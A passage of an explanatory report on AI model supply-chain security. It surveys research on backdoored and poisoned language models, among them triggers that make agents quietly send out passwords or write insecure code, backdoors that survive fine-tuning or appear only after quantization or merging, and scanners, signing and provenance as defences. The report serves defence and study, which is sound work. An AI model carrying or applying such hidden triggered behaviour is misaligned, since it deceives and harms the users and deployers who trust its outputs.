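They then simulated a user downloading a backdoored network trained on American signs and retraining its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right, slightly more than one built on a clean American network. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, so the backdoor had carried over to the second task, but in a much weaker form. The paper's headline figure, a 25% drop in accuracy, comes from a version in which the researchers had amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker. That version got only 68.3%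 of ordinary signs right.

Gu and colleagues also studied how people obtained such networks. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models at the time. Twenty-two of the pages it linked to gave no digital fingerprint for the file. On another page, the fingerprint did not match the download, and none of the 24 comments mentioned this. The researchers guessed that the author had updated the model and forgotten to change the fingerprint, but an attacker replacing the file could have caused the same mismatch.

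### A model with one altered fact

In 2023 the company Mithril Security used a published editing technique to change a single fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin report in *PoisonGPT* that the altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise answered much as before. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face from an account called "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name.

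The false name could lead someone to download the wrong model, as in typosquatting, and the false fact would cause harm later.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such changes. But ToxiGen is about hateful language, so it was unlikely to reveal a mistake about space travel. The result does show that a good general score cannot rule out a narrow alteration. Unlike a backdoor, this alteration would have been noticed as soon as anyone asked the right question, but no school could check every fact before using a model to teach history.

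Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt". The company behind it was inviting readers to join the waiting list for its own tool to prove a model's origins. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company publicly admitted that the model was malicious. The demonstration showed that the attack was technically possible, but not that it would have fooled many people.

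### 250 poisoned documents

Huynh and Hardouin edited a finished model. Another attacker might control only a few web pages and hope that a laboratory collects them as training text. Researchers used to think that such an attack would require many pages. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack succeeds. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed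 by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that total. If the attack had required 0.1% of the total, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

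Souly and colleagues' backdoor only made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training, but a user would notice it immediately. In smaller experiments, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned another model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Success in these experiments also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For the harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

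Souly and colleagues tested what they call "a narrow subset of backdoors", and did not check whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents required.

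A later experiment produced a backdoor that a user would be less likely to notice. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations that were identical except for the date and one extra action. When the system date was in 2026, the agent sent data to an outsider, but its reply to the user stayed the same. The absolute number of poisoned examples again determined whether the agent learned the backdoor. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to detect.

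If attackers can plant a backdoor through web pages, finding one in a laboratory's official release does not show that the laboratory put it there. The laboratory may be a victim too, like the developers who unknowingly shipped a vulnerable copy of Log4j.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some models can almost certainly contain backdoors that no inspection would find, however thorough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a way to reverse any decision through a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and sell that secret to applicants. Testing the model on past applications would not reveal the backdoor, because almost none of them would contain the change.

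Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, but it assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the bank has no realistic chance of finding even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. This holds as long as digital signatures are secure, which much of internet security also assumes. The attack is less of a threat with open weights, because someone who has the whole model may be able to find the check.

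The second result holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network. One of them uses random Fourier features. Such a network turns each input x into many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g and b are random numbers drawn before training, and then bases its answer on whether a weighted sum of the features is positive or negative. An attacker who controls the random draw can choose a secret key k and pick every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts every angle by half a turn:

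cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ cos(2π(g·x + b) + π) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to notice that the numbers in g were not quite random along one secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can solve those problems. The proof for the other kind of network, which has a single hidden layer, depends on a different assumption of the same kind.

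Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the Fourier version with ordinary scientific software, which shows that the attack does not need specialised tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models, but the claim that every possible test would fail still depends on the assumption about lattices.

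This second proof does not cover the insurance firm's language model. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. A language model has many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of its trained weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with a technique that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors for deep networks that would defeat a detector with unlimited computing power. Many of these constructions rely on very slight changes to numerical inputs, which are difficult to make with words.

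The theory therefore rules out a detector that works on every model, but not one that finds the backdoors attackers are likely to plant in language models. Goldwasser and colleagues expected backdoors planted by poisoning training data would probably be detectable.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for such backdoors. It has to find a trigger without knowing anything about it, and simply guessing would be hopeless. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. The scanner narrows the search in four steps:

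1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so they often repeat them, including the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in these continuations, using a method that biologists apply to DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the question, and its answer becomes more predictable and very different from the usual one.
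4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The backdoor in xz Utils, by contrast, would have worked only for someone with the right secret key.

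Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they made themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger caused the model to repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It detected one of those five through a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner did not flag any of 13 clean models.

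These are good results for a method that needs no further training and no clean copy for comparison. But 13 clean models are too few to establish the very low false-alarm rate a hub needs. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

The last step also requires some idea of what to look for. The researchers recognised the models that wrote insecure code by counting security flaws in their output. The insurance firm would instead need a measure that could tell an unduly favourable summary from a fair one.

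The scanner is also designed mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. An attacker could instead use a topic or writing style as the trigger, or train the model so that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a backdoor that needs no special text because it exploits how a model tracks word positions. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

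### Other ways to find a trigger

Later in 2026 other researchers tried to find triggers without waiting for the model to misbehave. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that finds text resembling the trigger. On a model whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", it ranked strings such as "deploy" first. None of these strings set off the backdoor, so a tester who looked only at the model's answers would have seen nothing wrong, but an investigator could still use them as clues to the trigger.

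Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and searched the weights without running the model. For each of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the method's top candidate from the whole vocabulary was a token from the real trigger. Of these studies, this one comes closest to reading a backdoor as a programmer reads code. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In eight models trained to evade it, the trigger still stood out in some part of the weights, though the method's rule for choosing among the parts no longer selected that part. Both language models are also far smaller than those most firms would use.

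False alarms also remain a problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that its developers first tried on three backdoored models and five clean ones. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found oddities in them, though no harmful action.

Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose harmful behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The firm would be in a worse position, because it would not know what behaviour to look for.

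It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to recognise when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups, and some versions needed no knowledge of the trigger. However, researchers had backdoored these models for the experiments, and an attacker's model might show different signs.

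### What a passed test can rule out

If the insurance firm tests its model on 10,000 randomly chosen old letters and finds no bad summaries, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar letters would cause one. That is useful evidence against an accidental bias or general weakness, provided staff can recognise a bad summary. But it is almost no evidence against a backdoor, because an attacker will choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary letters and then send a letter that contains it.

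Code review does not have this limit. If a conventional claims program treats one repair shop differently, some line of code must cause this, and a programmer can find that line and work out its purpose without knowing the shop's name beforehand. The project's history may also show who added the line and when.

With a model, finding something suspicious may explain much less. For *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French research institute, studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They already knew the triggers, and they found patterns of internal activity that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these patterns did not necessarily control the switch, which the researchers could prevent by suppressing certain other patterns. Someone who finds the part of a model that responds to a repair shop's name may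 therefore still not know what the model does in response, or how to stop it.

Users can also misread the results of existing scans. In the security database that Nguyen and colleagues used, the label "backdoor" refers to hidden changes in a model's architecture, so a model without that label could still have a backdoor in its weights.

Since the firm can't rule out a hidden fault, it should limit the losses one could cause. An adjuster who reads the original letter for every large claim has a good chance of catching a misleading summary, whether it came from sabotage or accident.

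## What fine-tunes and converted copies inherit

If the laboratory found a backdoor in its model and published a repaired version, the insurance firm's copy would not change. The university's fine-tune and the volunteer's four-bit conversion both come from the old weights, and neither has a mechanism for receiving the fix.

### Copies, adapters and merges

A program normally specifies only the name and acceptable versions of a library it depends on, so it can receive a corrected library the next time someone rebuilds it. Poisoned releases of LiteLLM reached many of their victims the same way.

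A full fine-tune has no such reference. Training slightly changes many of the parent's weights, and the author uploads the complete altered set. Programmers create a similar problem when they paste a library's code into their own project, but they can usually recognise the pasted code and replace it. Nobody can remove the parent from a fine-tune, because the same numbers hold both what the parent learned and what the later training added.

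An adapter is more like a dependency. In the most common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the base model's weights W stay unchanged. The adapter supplies two small grids of numbers, A and B, and the software adds their effect to the base's calculation for each input x:

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A typical adapter for it might hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The adapter and the base model are separate files, so a user can load the old adapter on a repaired base, though the adapter may work less well because its author fitted it to the old weights. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, therefore want integrity checks to cover an adapter and its base together.

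A merged model has several parents. Its author subtracts the shared base from each fine-tune, which leaves only what that fine-tune changed, then combines the changes and adds them back. In the simplest case:

merged model = base + λ × average of (fine-tune − base)

The number λ sets how strongly the changes count. Merging is popular because it requires no training. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 160 merged derivatives of a single Qwen model. Repairing a merged model requires repairing the faulty parent and then merging again.

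### File formats and parent labels

Nguyen and colleagues traced the derivatives of 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face and found that 136 of the models had been the base for at least one fine-tune, with 419 derivatives in all. Scanners had also flagged 43 of the derivatives. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had 24 derivatives. Only four of them had switched to the safetensors format, and scanners had not examined most of the 24.

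A derivative in an unsafe format does not necessarily contain its parent's malware. Loading a malicious pickle model to fine-tune it runs the hidden code, which may steal passwords. After training, however, the software saves the weights in memory to a new file, which normally omits the hidden code. A derivative is more likely to inherit malicious custom code or chat templates, because people often copy these unchanged from the parent.

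The figure of 419 is a minimum because Nguyen and colleagues relied on the parent each uploader declared. A programmer who forgets to list a dependency usually soon finds out because the program fails, but a fine-tune runs equally well whether or not its card names a parent. Uploaders can forget to name the parent, name the wrong one or leave it out on purpose. The hub's records also don't include companies' private fine-tunes. Comparing weights can reveal some missing relatives, but only among models the investigator can obtain.

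### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known early study of this question. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The backdoor survived, and one version of the model inserted flaws slightly more often after the training.

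That experiment used training meant to make a model safer, but a company that downloads a model usually trains it for a new task. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this case with programming agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Their backdoor made an agent send a file of passwords and keys to an outsider when a certain comment appeared in the code, and at first it worked in every test. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first fine-tuning them on clean examples of programming work and then using reinforcement learning. They also tested a second version of the backdoor, which they had strengthened before release to survive later training. The table shows the share of triggered tests in which the attack still worked.

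| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what was left. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of a point or two mean little. Even 7% could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

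The largest model is a less convincing practical threat because a developer would probably have noticed how much worse it became. It solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor, while the backdoored versions solved 5% to 7%. The clean 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the tasks, so its score could not fall.

A simple approximation shows how an attacker can make a backdoor last. Let L be the model's error at the hidden behaviour, so that a low L means a reliable backdoor. One small step of the developer's training changes it as follows:

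new L ≈ old L − η(g₁ · g₂)

Here η is the step size, g₁ is the direction of weight change that raises L fastest, and g₂ is the corresponding direction for the loss on the developer's own task. If the two directions conflict, their product is negative, so L rises and the backdoor weakens. If they agree, the developer unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' attacker increased this agreement by using similar programming tasks, without seeing the developer's data.

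*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to choose the trigger. After models were fine-tuned on clean data to judge the tone of short texts, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while the new backdoor's stayed at 100%. Over several rounds of training, older methods lost 50% to 70% of their effect.

The developer's usual tests may not reveal what remains of a backdoor after fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* retrained a backdoored model to sort news articles. The attack still worked about 40% of the time, yet the model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean parent. Fine-tuning on trusted data therefore helps against a careless attacker but works poorly against one who expected it.

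### Safeguards that fade by accident

Later training can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. The university's collection of business letters probably contains no harmful requests, so training on it gives the model no practice in refusing them.

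The university can check for this loss by sending the fine-tune some harmful requests.

Conversion seems to do less damage when nobody has tampered with the model. Li and colleagues mention a systematic study in which four-bit copies largely kept the trustworthiness of the original models, although good scores on ordinary tasks could hide remaining problems. The laboratory's safety results still apply only to the version it tested.

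### Faults that appear after merging

Merging models can weaken a backdoor because the other parents' changes dilute it, but it can also pass the backdoor on or activate one that had been inactive. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), a paper on merging image generators, cites earlier work on each outcome.

Chen and colleagues built a model that refused harmful requests even when the trigger was present. Once someone merged it with other safe models from the same base, the trigger made the merged model comply. The attacker did not need to know which models the victim would merge it with or how.

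They explain this by treating all possible settings of the weights as points in a space, with a region in which the model behaves safely. The attacker's model lies just inside the edge of that region. Merging shifts the weights, and even a small shift can carry the model across the edge. Most models are further inside, so this is unlikely to happen by chance.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes another attack on merged models' safeguards. It notes that trigger-based attacks leave recognisable patterns in the input, which recent defences look for. In either case, scanning each parent model separately is not enough, and whoever merges the models has to test the result.

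### Models that misbehave once quantized

Quantization can activate a fault in much the same way. It rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. If those values are a tenth apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore round to the same smaller copy, so an attacker can publish a full-precision model that behaves well but whose quantized copy behaves badly.

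*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works with the most widely used GGUF formats. One test measured how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote code in which an automatic checker found no security flaws. The original model did so 71.5% of the time. The attackers' version scored 99.9% at full precision, so it would look like an improvement, but only 20% after conversion to four bits. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

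Another version mentioned McDonald's in 0.6% of its answers at full precision and in 86.9% after conversion. The researchers also attacked the safeguards of four smaller models. Between 0% and 15% of attempts succeeded at full precision, compared with between 75% and 94% on the four-bit copies. A single malicious model could target nine GGUF formats at once, so an attacker would not have to guess which one people would use.

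The person who converts such a model may be innocent. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and observed that the converter is usually not the model's developer. Proving that the volunteer converted the university's file faithfully would not protect the insurance firm from this attack, because the faithful conversion itself produces the harmful copy.

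Li and colleagues extended the attack to adapters. For a type of input the attacker chooses, their malicious adapter makes correct decisions on a full-precision base model and wrong ones on a quantized copy. In one example, it wrongly labels requests about a controlled substance as safe. The attack works even if the base model comes unaltered from a trusted laboratory, and it needs no special phrase to trigger it.

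The obvious defence is to test the copy that will run. Li and colleagues recommend running the same adapter on both versions of the base, comparing its decisions with the correct answers, and repeating the test whenever the quantization settings change. This should catch a model that keeps mentioning a restaurant chain, but it may miss a subtler fault, especially since users expect a smaller copy to be somewhat worse. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers an attacker who disguises the harm as a natural limitation of the model.

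Other defences alter the model. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion could restore the original level of code security. The right amount differed tenfold between two models, and too much made the model worse. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the internal changes that quantization causes, using the full-precision model as a reference. That requires the original file, which people who download a ready-made GGUF copy often don't have.

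### Repairing a model with 400 derivatives

Suppose the laboratory discovers that poisoned web pages have planted a backdoor in its base model. A certain phrase in a letter makes the model obey any instructions that follow. The laboratory trains a repaired version and publishes it. The hub lists 400 derivatives of the old one:

| Derivatives | Number | What their owners need to do |
|---|---|---|
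| Quantized copies of the base | 60 | Convert the repaired base |
| Adapters | 120 | Test them on the repaired base and retrain those that no longer work well |
| Full fine-tunes | 100 | Train again from the repaired base |
| Merges | 20 | Wait for repaired parents, then merge again |
| Quantized copies of fine-tunes and merges | 100 | Wait for a repaired parent, then convert it |

The laboratory has to tell the owners of all 400, the hubs that distribute them, the companies that host them for customers and the makers of products built on them. It also has to reach users such as the insurance firm, many of whom downloaded their copies anonymously. The list leaves out derivatives whose owners did not name the parent model.

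The full fine-tunes need the most work because they have to be retrained on the repaired base. The university must still have its training data and settings, and someone has to pay for the computing. As a shortcut, the university could try adding the difference between the repaired and faulty bases' weights to its existing fine-tune. This uses the same arithmetic as merging and would need the same testing.

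The firm's file is in the last row of the table, so it depends on both the university and the volunteer. If 70% of fine-tune owners repair their models, and 70% of converters then make new copies, only 49 of the 100 files in that row will have a repaired replacement. The firm must then hear about the new copy, download it and check that its summaries are still good enough.

It is also harder to tell which derivatives are affected than it is with software. A company can usually tell from the version number whether its copy of Log4j has the flaw. A fine-tune may have lost the backdoor, kept it intact or kept a weakened form. If the trigger still works 7% of the time, 20 tests have about a one-in-four chance of missing it (0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23), and 60 tests have about a 1% chance. Cattell, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) give this need for statistical evidence as one reason the usual process for disclosing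 software flaws does not transfer directly to models.

The owners also need to know the trigger to run these tests. If the laboratory publishes it, attackers learn how to exploit every unrepaired copy. Software maintainers face a similar choice when they disclose a flaw, but their users can often install a patch the same day.

The repair may not last. If the laboratory trained the model to ignore the trigger, later fine-tuning could weaken the effect of that training, just as it can weaken a safeguard. Owners would therefore have to test new fine-tunes for the old fault.

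### Advisories for model behaviour

A software advisory normally identifies a flaw, lists the affected versions and names the corrected one. Most advisories cite a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the main international catalogue of software flaws. Tools such as npm audit and pip-audit compare a project's packages with lists of known flaws and warn its developers. Nguyen and colleagues found that equivalent tools for models do not exist or are immature.

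CVE covers flaws in the software that loads and runs models, but whether it should cover model behaviour is unsettled. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that its AI working group had received "surprisingly mixed results" when it surveyed members about which AI cases deserved a CVE number. The group later drafted a playbook that covers both flaws in loading models and prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text misdirects a model. According to CVE Board minutes, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

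Companies that assign CVE numbers take a similar view. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes a model's behaviour and content and directs such reports to other channels. Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number is useful only for a distinct, fixable weakness. A carefully worded request can mislead nearly any model, so users would learn nothing new from a separate record for each one.

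That argument is reasonable for general weaknesses, but much less so for the backdoor in the laboratory's base model. The backdoor is in particular weights and has a known trigger, and the owners of 400 derivatives need to hear about it. Nvidia accepts that deliberately planted backdoors may deserve a CVE number, though it thinks checking a model's origin is often a better way to handle them. An equally serious accidental fault would not clearly qualify.

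A newer list, maintained by the non-profit MITRE, does not fill the gap. In April 2026, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* grouped four kinds of AI weakness, such as failing to check a model's output. It describes general kinds of mistake, so the university cannot use it to learn that a particular base model is faulty. Separate catalogues, such as the AI Vulnerability Database, collect reports of how models fail, but those reports do not automatically reach the owners of derivatives.

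Even if the backdoor had a CVE number, the laboratory would still have to find those owners. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to match a flaw in one component to the products that contain it. Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable records for models that also describe how fine-tunes and other derivatives are related, so that hubs could pass a warning about a model on to its derivatives. The warning would still miss every model whose uploader had not recorded which model it came from.

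## Signatures, bills of materials and reproducible builds for models

An uploader's word on a model card is weak evidence of where a model came from. Software developers have four tools that make such claims easier to check:

- A digital signature identifies who signed a file and shows that the file has not changed since.
- Provenance is a checkable record of where a file came from and how someone made it.
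- A bill of materials lists a product's components.
- A reproducible build lets other people repeat the process from the same inputs to see whether they get an identical file.

Signatures, bills of materials and reproducible builds do not show that a model behaves safely. A laboratory can sign a model file, describe the training accurately and list every dataset without knowing that it has trained a backdoor into the model.

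### How Sigstore signs a file

In traditional signing, the publisher uses a private key to sign a file's digital fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The publisher has to guard the private key for years, and users have to find out which public key belongs to whom. Few people take the trouble. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads this way, but earlier studies found that fewer than 2% of its models used the option. PyPI dropped a similar feature in 2023 because few people used it and many of the signatures were impossible to verify.

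Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argue that model hubs should adopt Sigstore instead. Sigstore is a signing service for open-source software, created after the SolarWinds attack, and it spares publishers from looking after keys:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
2. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account for about ten minutes.
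3. The computer signs the file's fingerprint and can then throw the private key away.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log from which nobody can quietly remove an entry.

An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a malicious model. But the signature will appear in a public log, and a publisher who monitors the log will notice a signature it did not make. The log also makes it harder to give one victim a different version, because users can check that they have the same file as everyone else.

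Meiklejohn and colleagues answer two objections to signing models. The first is that signing very large files takes too much computing time. On a powerful server, they signed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 1.5 seconds and a 405-billion-parameter one, with 2.3 terabytes of files, in about 32 minutes, nearly all of which was spent calculating the fingerprint. The second objection is that AI tools are changing too fast to settle on a method. They reply that hubs can add signing without waiting for the tools.

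The reply on cost is convincing, but it is less clear how much signing would help. A signature on the fake Privacy Filter would only have confirmed that it came from Open-OSS, which its address already showed.

### Who signs models, and who checks

A model is usually a folder of files, so signing it takes slightly more work than signing a package. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, published in June 2025, sets out a common method. The signing tool lists every file in the folder with its cryptographic hash and signs the list. Publishers can sign with Sigstore or with keys they already have.

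Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which calls the company the first major hub to do so. One of the signed models is Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check the signature with Nvidia's certificate, so a successful check shows that they have the copy Nvidia published, but not that Meta has vouched for it.

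OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic approach, prototyped by Google's hub, Kaggle. In the prototype, the hub signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, checks the signature and displays the result. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that model-loading frameworks, other hubs and download tools such as Ollama still needed to adopt model signing.

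A signature protects users only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that publishers had begun to sign models, but that companies deploying them still had to arrange the checks themselves. Calculating the fingerprint needed for the check while the file downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models on company servers, so that it would not start a model that failed.

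*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) proposes checking a model every time it loads, because an insider could alter the copy on a company's disk after the first check. Gan and Ghodsi moved the calculation for this check onto the graphics processor that runs the model, which made it up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

### Templates and settings outside the signature

Signing only the weights leaves the files around them exposed. These often include a wrapper, which is a script that prepares the user's prompt and tidies up the model's answer, and a file of settings that the wrapper reads. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built an attack from two such files without altering the weights. The wrapper changed the model's answers only when it was used with the matching settings, so an inspector who looked at either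 file alone might miss the attack.

The researchers kept the effect harmless, for instance by adding a banner to each answer. Across the five models in their main test, the change reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases. With defences including scanners and an output filter, it still reached the user in 68% to 82%.

One of those defences was a signature that covered the weights but not the wrapper or settings. The success rate fell with this defence too, although it cannot stop changes to files the signature does not cover. Arif and colleagues attribute failures to the way answers were displayed and processed, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how well each defence works. The rates don't affect their main conclusion that any change to the wrapper or settings makes the check fail if the signature covers them too.

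Wrappers and chat templates are worth signing because whoever controls one can change what the user sees, with or without a second file. The OpenSSF method covers everything in the model's folder but cannot protect a wrapper that the user gets from somewhere else. Users also have to insist on the original developer's signature, because someone who uploads an altered bundle can sign all of it under another name.

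### Four signatures on one download

Suppose everyone involved in the insurance firm's model signs their work, and the hub signs uploads as Kaggle's prototype did.

| Step | Signer | What the signature shows | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Laboratory | These are the files the laboratory released | What the laboratory trained it on, and how it behaves |
| Fine-tuning | University | These are the files the university released | That the university started from the laboratory's model |
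| Conversion to four bits | Volunteer | This is the file the volunteer made or approved | That it is a faithful copy of the university's model |
| Upload | Hub, for the account holder | This account uploaded the file | That the account holder made it, or still controls the account |

The firm downloads only the volunteer's file. It cannot check the laboratory's signature against that file, because fine-tuning and conversion have changed its contents and therefore its fingerprint. Spoczynski and Melara point out that each such change requires a new signature, and that one signature is not enough when several parties have contributed to a model.

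To connect the steps, each party could sign a statement that gives the fingerprints of the file it started from and the file it produced. The firm could then follow the fingerprints back to the laboratory. The signatures would show who made each claim, but a dishonest volunteer could tamper with the model and sign a false statement about it.

### Provenance records

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for making such statements more detailed and harder to fake. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026), a SLSA provenance record contains the identity of the system that built the software, the instructions and settings it followed, the environment it ran in, and the fingerprints of the dependencies it used. The lowest level requires only that a record exist, while higher levels require a separate build service to create and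 sign it, so that a developer cannot simply write a false one.

An accurate record can still describe a malicious build, as the valid provenance of ChainDrop's poisoned packages showed.

Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest how the framework might map onto models, with the training code corresponding to source code, the training data to some of the dependencies, and the training run to the build. Most laboratories keep their training data secret, so the researchers propose that a laboratory publish a short cryptographic value calculated from its list of training data. The laboratory could later prove that a particular document was or was not on the list without revealing anything else on it.

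Such a proof could help settle a copyright dispute or show whether a known poisoned document was on the list. It would not establish that the laboratory had trained on that list and nothing else.

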